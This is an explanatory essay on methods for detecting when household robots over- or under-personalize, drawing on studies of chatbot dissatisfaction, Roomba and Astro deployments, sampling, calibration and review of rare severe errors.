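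## How to detect each error in a working home

If a maker counts only complaints, it will greatly underestimate how often its robots over-personalize or under-personalize. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant for signs of dissatisfaction and found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, but only 199 complaints and 65 clicks on the dislike button. The larger figures include false alarms, since people sometimes repeat a request for reasons other than dissatisfaction, but complaints and dislikes clearly capture very little of the dissatisfaction.

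Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model flagged failures in 62,557 of them. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of those, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%. Many of the conversations consisted of a single request, so the user had no chance to object, but half of the failures were invisible even in longer conversations. Newer models failed less often on 2,000 of the same requests, though that test couldn't measure how users would have reacted.

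Some people don't know they can correct a system. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced chatbot users often gave up, and one said, "I didn't know it was possible." A grandmother who thinks of the robot as an appliance would see no reason to correct it.

Software can detect only a little of the dissatisfaction that people don't state. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect it from users' messages, using conversations in which users had reported whether they were dissatisfied. The best result in English was about 33%, on a measure where guessing would score 17.8% and perfect detection 100%.

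### People who adapt to the machine

Under-personalizing is especially easy to miss, because people often change their home or their habits instead of correcting a machine. In 2007 and 2008, researchers gave Roomba robot vacuums to 30 households around Atlanta and followed each for about six months, making 149 visits in all (Sung, Christensen and Grinter, 2009, *Robots in the Wild*). *Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010) reports that before the robots arrived, every household expected to use one throughout the home. Once it was running, people folded up rugs, put a book under a lamp so that the robot wouldn't climb its base, and cut the tassels off a rug. They also forgave accidents, including a broken full-length mirror, because they thought the robot was still learning.

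Many households ended up running the Roomba in one room at a time. One family had planned to use it on all three floors, but after six months used it mainly in busy areas such as the kitchen and living room. Those early Roombas didn't learn household rules. A robot that did, and that measured its performance by how often people interrupted it, would have recorded steady improvement while the family did more of the work.

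This still happens with newer robots. Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues (2021), in *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, studied 24 Danish households with robot vacuums and lawnmowers. Several had removed door thresholds, and one had bought longer legs for the couch. One couple borrowed a robot for ten days, then looked for a flat that would suit one and signed a lease.

People also adapt to machines that learn. Yang and Newman interviewed a Nest owner whose thermostat had learned a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it and from then on adjusted the temperature no more than three times a day, so that the device would have less to misinterpret. Anyone counting his corrections would have wrongly concluded that the Nest had learned his preferences.

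Continued ownership is a poor measure too. Fink, Bauwens and colleagues gave Roombas to nine Swiss households for *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (2013). After six months, three households had made the robot part of their routine, two had stopped using it and four used it now and then. The four occasional users said they wouldn't buy one, but all wanted to keep theirs.

### Robots that create their own evidence

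Over-personalizing can go undetected because a robot that acts on a wrong belief can prevent itself from seeing evidence against it. Suppose the robot in the example household wrongly concludes that nobody wants the living room vacuumed in the morning. It stops vacuuming then and counts each morning without an objection as confirmation.

Lee, Atrash and colleagues ran into the problem with Amazon's Astro and describe it in *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to hang out near people*. An early version recorded where people used the robot at each hour and waited in the room with the most use. But people use a robot more when it is nearby, so waiting in a room raised that room's count. The robots settled into one or two rooms, and Amazon employees who had an Astro at home often found it waiting in an empty room.

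The researchers' remedy was to have the robot sometimes try other rooms. It picks room r with probability

P(r) = (1 − ε) × c_r/C + ε/N

Here c_r is the number of times people have used the robot in room r, C is the total for all rooms, N is the number of rooms and ε sets how much the robot explores. Suppose a home has five rooms, with eight uses in the kitchen, two in the living room and none elsewhere. If ε is 0.2, the robot picks the kitchen 68% of the time, the living room 20% and each of the others 4%. Because it sometimes goes to the unused rooms, it will eventually find out if someone wants it in one of them, such as the study.

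A robot could test its household rules in the same way, by occasionally going back to the shared default. That is reasonable for a rule about a loaf of bread, but when a mistake would do real harm, the robot should ask instead. For example, it should ask whether it can now vacuum outside the grandmother's door at half past nine, rather than doing it to see whether anyone objects.

### Comparing decisions with and without memory

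A maker can look for both errors with one test. Each time the robot makes a decision, its planner runs twice on the same request and view of the room, once with its memory of the household and once without. The robot carries out only the action chosen with memory. The maker then sorts the decisions by whether the two runs agreed, draws a random sample from each group, and asks the household what the robot should have done.

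Suppose the robot makes 1,000 decisions in the example household.

| | The two runs differed | The two runs agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 60 | 940 |
| Sampled | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong, according to the household | 8 (40%) | 3 (6%) |
| Estimated errors | 24 over-personalized | 56 under-personalized |
| Plausible range | 11 to 38 | 12 to 156 |

In the first group's eight wrong decisions, the robot acted on its memory when the default would have been right. Applying that 40% error rate to all 60 decisions gives 24 over-personalized actions. In the second group's three wrong decisions, the robot followed the default but broke a household rule it hadn't learned. Applying that 6% error rate to all 940 decisions gives about 56 under-personalized actions.

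Under-personalizing can cause more mistakes in total even when its error rate is lower. The household objected to 6% of the sampled decisions where the two runs agreed and 40% of those where they differed, but the runs agreed on almost 16 times as many decisions. A robot that has learned little will seldom depart from its defaults, so the two runs will agree on nearly all its decisions.

The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far a sample of this size could be from the truth. Finding 3 errors in 50 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 17%, and 8 in 20 with roughly 19% to 64%. The ranges for the number of each error overlap, so the maker can't yet tell which error is more common. Asking the household about more decisions in the second group would help most. If the household objected to 12 of 200 such decisions, the rate would still be 6%, but the range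 would shrink to about 30 to 95 errors.

The comparison needs several precautions:

- A language model can give different answers to the same input. The maker should also run the planner twice without memory, because if those runs differ in 15 of 1,000 decisions, chance could explain about a quarter of the 60 differences.
- The household should be able to answer "neither". If the robot put the bread in the fridge, the default was the counter and the family wanted it in the bread bin, the robot learned the wrong rule, but the default wouldn't have been right either.
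- The planner may ignore a rule that is in memory. The two runs then agree, and the mistake looks like a rule the robot never learned. Checking what was in memory at the time shows whether the fault lies in learning or in use.
- Decisions to do nothing count too. A robot that wrongly leaves crumbs on the floor has made a mistake, but a list of completed actions won't include it.

### How to ask the household

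The maker should ask household members about one decision at a time, soon after the event. Sung and colleagues found that by the two-month visit, people struggled to describe how they used their Roomba. One woman said she didn't keep track of it any more than she did her fridge or microwave. The researchers also asked people to keep a record, but dropped the idea after only one person in the first four households did so.

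Vague questions can miss a real difference. When Lee and colleagues asked six people whether Astro moved around "the right amount", the answers for two versions of its software did not differ significantly. But when they asked whether it should move more or less, people wanted more movement from the old version and about the same amount from the new one.

People may also answer out of politeness or guilt. When asked why it had hardly used the robot, one household in the Roomba study said it should have used it more. The researchers suspected that participants stressed the robot's good points because they associated it with the people who had brought it. A family test should therefore hide which action came from memory, so that nobody feels they are judging the robot.

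Questioning household members together is good for establishing what happened, but the grandmother is more likely to say that she minded if her son isn't in the room. Sung and colleagues interviewed household members together and found it useful that they could dispute each other's accounts, but collected the adults' ratings individually. Fink and colleagues had family members rate the robot in front of each other and acknowledge that this may have biased the answers.

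Seventy questions are a lot for one family, though at two a day they would take only five weeks. A language model could judge the decisions instead, but it would probably be too lenient. UXBench tested 26 models on an equal mix of chatbot answers that users had liked and disliked. The best overall, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized 89% of the liked answers but only 62% of the disliked ones, and DeepSeek V3 recognized 12% of the disliked ones. A model like that could help choose which decisions to ask the family about, but its verdicts would make the robot look better than it is.

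### Signals from everyday use

Between such tests, a maker can watch for patterns in what people do. Each has at least one innocent or misleading explanation.

| Signal | What it may indicate | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated corrections in one direction, such as stopping the vacuum earlier each time | Under-personalizing: the default doesn't suit this home | One member with strong views, or a temporary change such as an illness |
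| Corrections only when guests are present | Over-personalizing: the robot applies a family rule too widely | Embarrassment in front of guests, or simply more people to notice mistakes |
| Someone undoes what the robot did within minutes | Either error | Someone needed the object, or two members disagree |
| The family stops giving the robot a certain task | Either error, after the family gave up | The task was seasonal, or the novelty wore off |

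The robot can narrow down the explanation for a correction by recording who made it and what the robot had just done. If the father takes the loaf out of the fridge and makes toast, he hasn't corrected anything. If he moves it to the counter and leaves it there three days in a row, he is probably correcting the robot. If the mother then puts it back in the fridge each evening, the two of them disagree about where it belongs.

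*TRACE* (2026) describes a system that gives such signals different weights when it looks for dissatisfied users of software agents. An explicit signal, such as a thumbs-down, has a weight of 1, and the implicit ones have weights of 0.8 or 0.5. The system multiplies each weight by its confidence that the signal is present and keeps only the highest result:

c = max(weight × confidence)

It investigates a session if c is at least 0.7 or if there is any explicit signal. Under this rule, a signal with a weight of 0.5 can never trigger an investigation by itself, however often it occurs. That may suit a short session with an agent, but in a home, repetition is often the evidence. If a family turns the thermostat up by half a degree every evening for a month, the maker can learn something that no single evening would show. A home system should therefore add up signals over time.

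Mechanical faults can look like either error. A robot that blocks the hallway at night may have learned a bad parking spot, or it may have failed to reach its charger. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends recording how often a robot docks successfully, how often its speech recognition activates by mistake and how many alerts it gives. With those records, a maker can set aside the cases in which the robot selected the right action but failed to carry it out.

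### Results for each member

An average for the household can hide one person's bad experience. Suppose the maker samples 200 decisions and finds 16 wrong, an error rate of 8%. If 20 of the 200 mainly affected the grandmother and 8 of those were wrong, her error rate is 40%, compared with about 4% for everyone else. The maker should report the worst-served member's error rate along with the average, and collect enough answers about each person to make that rate meaningful.

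Detecting these errors requires asking people who aren't the main user. Eighteen of the 19 people in charge of the thermostat in Yang and Newman's households were men, and in 15 of those households the researchers interviewed nobody else. Schneiders and colleagues spoke only to the self-described main user in 21 of their 24 households. Main users usually know the device best, but they may be the least likely to suffer from its mistakes.

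The person who sets up a device may not be the person who keeps it working. In the Taiwanese families that Hong and colleagues interviewed, control over the technology could be separate from the daily work of monitoring, adjusting and reminding. If the father holds the account and the mother quietly fixes the robot's mistakes, a satisfaction survey sent to the account holder will miss the parent who knows about those mistakes.

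### Testing in households the robot hasn't learned from

A maker that adjusts its software until it works well in 50 test homes may have fitted it to the quirks of those homes. It should keep some households out of development and use them only for the final test. The robot still learns each family's rules there, as it would for any customer. But if the maker uses the results to change the defaults, the thresholds or the amount of pooling, those homes are no longer a fair test.

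The household also needs time to get used to the robot. Sung and colleagues found that the way people used their Roombas changed more between two weeks and two months than between two months and six, and they recommend studying a home robot for at least two months. The right period probably varies with the task, but a two-week trial would mostly measure how a family treats a robot that is still new to them.

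The maker should count households, not decisions, when it works out how certain its results are. Fifty decisions in one home share the same family, layout and habits, so they provide much less information than one decision from each of 50 homes. If ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same home, m decisions there are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.2. A test with 50 decisions in each of 30 homes covers 1,500 decisions but is worth only about 139 independent ones. Ten decisions in each of 150 homes would be worth about 536 for the same number of questions.

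When a maker compares two versions of its software, it can calculate the difference within each home and then average those differences. This removes much of the noise, because a home that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. Wang and Srivastava used this method in their simulated homes and found that the last-seen memory scored 5.2 percentage points lower (plus or minus 4.0) when it updated only at night. It did worse in 8 of the 10 homes.

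### Amazon's comparison of two robot behaviours

Lee and colleagues used a similar design in real homes to test Astro's new positioning software. Each household had the old version for at least seven days and then the new one for as long. The new version chose rooms with the formula for exploration, left a room if nobody was there, searched at most three rooms, and turned to face anyone it found. The researchers measured how much of the time the robot detected people while the participant was at home.

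| Where the household kept the charger | Change in points | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | +8 | 4% | 12% |
| Family room | +8 | 4% | 12% |
| Kitchen | +6 | 10% | 16% |
| Office | +6 | 19% | 25% |
| Hallway | +1 | 6% | 7% |

The average rise is 5.8 points. If the versions were equally good, all five homes would improve by chance about one time in 32. The results for separate homes also exposed a fault in the home with the charger in the hallway, where the robot mistook people walking past for company and stayed put.

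However, the robot did the measuring itself, and the new version looked around and faced people, so it would have detected more of them even if it had spent no more time near them. The participants' ratings support a real improvement. Their median agreement that Astro was in the same rooms as people rose from 2.5 to 4 out of 7, and their median satisfaction rose from 2 to 5.5. But only six people gave ratings, all of them worked on Astro, and everyone tried the new version second.

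For one result, the researchers compared 2,124 detections of people with 1,521 others. They treated each detection as independent, although they all came from a handful of homes, so the statistical test made the difference look more certain than it was. The difference was still large, with people typically 8 degrees from the centre of the robot's view instead of 30. Lee and colleagues say they wanted quick guidance for a product rather than findings that apply to every home.

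A maker could adapt the design to household rules by switching memory on for some weeks and off for others, in a random order for each home. Unlike running the planner twice, this would show how people react over time. The test should cover only rules that can be broken with little harm, and families should be told about it beforehand. When a Roomba broke down and the researchers asked its owner to try fixing it herself, she angrily and wrongly accused them of giving everyone a robot "preprogrammed to fail". The same accusation would be fair if a maker secretly switched off a family's rules.

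### Checking the robot's confidence

A robot that weighs how bad each mistake would be relies on its estimate of how likely a household rule is to apply. Those estimates are calibrated if, for example, the rule applies in about 70% of the cases where the robot puts the chance at 70%. A maker can check this by taking a random sample of decisions, grouping them by the robot's estimate, and asking the households whether the rule applied.

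| Robot's estimate | Cases | Rule really applied |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 15 (15%) |
| 50% | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| 90% | 80 | 56 (70%) |

This robot is overconfident in both its low and high estimates, which leads to opposite errors. Under the earlier assumptions about waking a baby, it should stop vacuuming if the chance of a quiet rule is above 9%. It estimates 5% when the true chance is 15%, so it vacuums and under-personalizes. In another case, wrongly leaving the default is four times as bad as wrongly keeping it, so the robot should override the default only if the chance of a household rule against it is above 80%. It estimates 90% when the true chance is 70%, so it overrides the default and over-personalizes.

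A common summary is the average gap between estimate and outcome, weighted by the number of cases:

calibration error = Σ (n_k/n) × |estimate_k − outcome_k|

Here n_k is the number of cases in group k and n is the total. For this robot, the weighted average gap is (100 × 10 + 60 × 0 + 80 × 20)/240, or about 11 percentage points. The maker still needs the table, because the average doesn't show whether the robot is too confident or too cautious, or whether the gap falls near a threshold that matters.

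The maker can correct the estimates by having the robot treat its "90%" as 70%, then check the correction in other held-out homes. The sample has to be random. Complaints can't serve as the sample because almost all of them are about cases where someone thinks the robot was wrong.

### Rare and severe mistakes

Random sampling will almost never catch a rare disaster. Suppose the robot lets a stranger into the house once in every 10,000 decisions. Nine out of ten batches of 1,000 decisions won't include this error. If a batch does include it, and the planner made the same decision in both runs, the chance that the error is among the 50 sampled decisions is about 5%.

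A clean record is weak evidence too. After n trials without a failure, a maker can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The maker would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the robot wrongly opens the door less than once in 1,000 trials, and no family will provide that many.

Makers should therefore review every decision of certain kinds instead of a sample. These include opening an outside door, handling medicine, using the cooker, blocking someone's way and telling one member of the household something private about another. Makers can also stage dangerous situations in a mock flat, with an actor at the door who claims to be the plumber from last week. Running each scene with and without the system's memory would show whether an old note, such as "let the plumber in", leads it to act unsafely where its default would have been safe.

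Any report should also list severe errors separately. If a robot cut its misplaced loaves from 56 to 10 but let in one stranger, its total error count would fall sharply, even though the family would have good reason to return it.

Reviewing private disclosures requires particular care, because the person harmed may never find out and the review itself could repeat the harm. Suppose the mother has asked the robot for the number of a refuge, and her husband is the account holder. A message asking him whether the robot answered correctly would reveal her request. The maker should ask only her, when she is alone, or test the situation in the mock flat instead.
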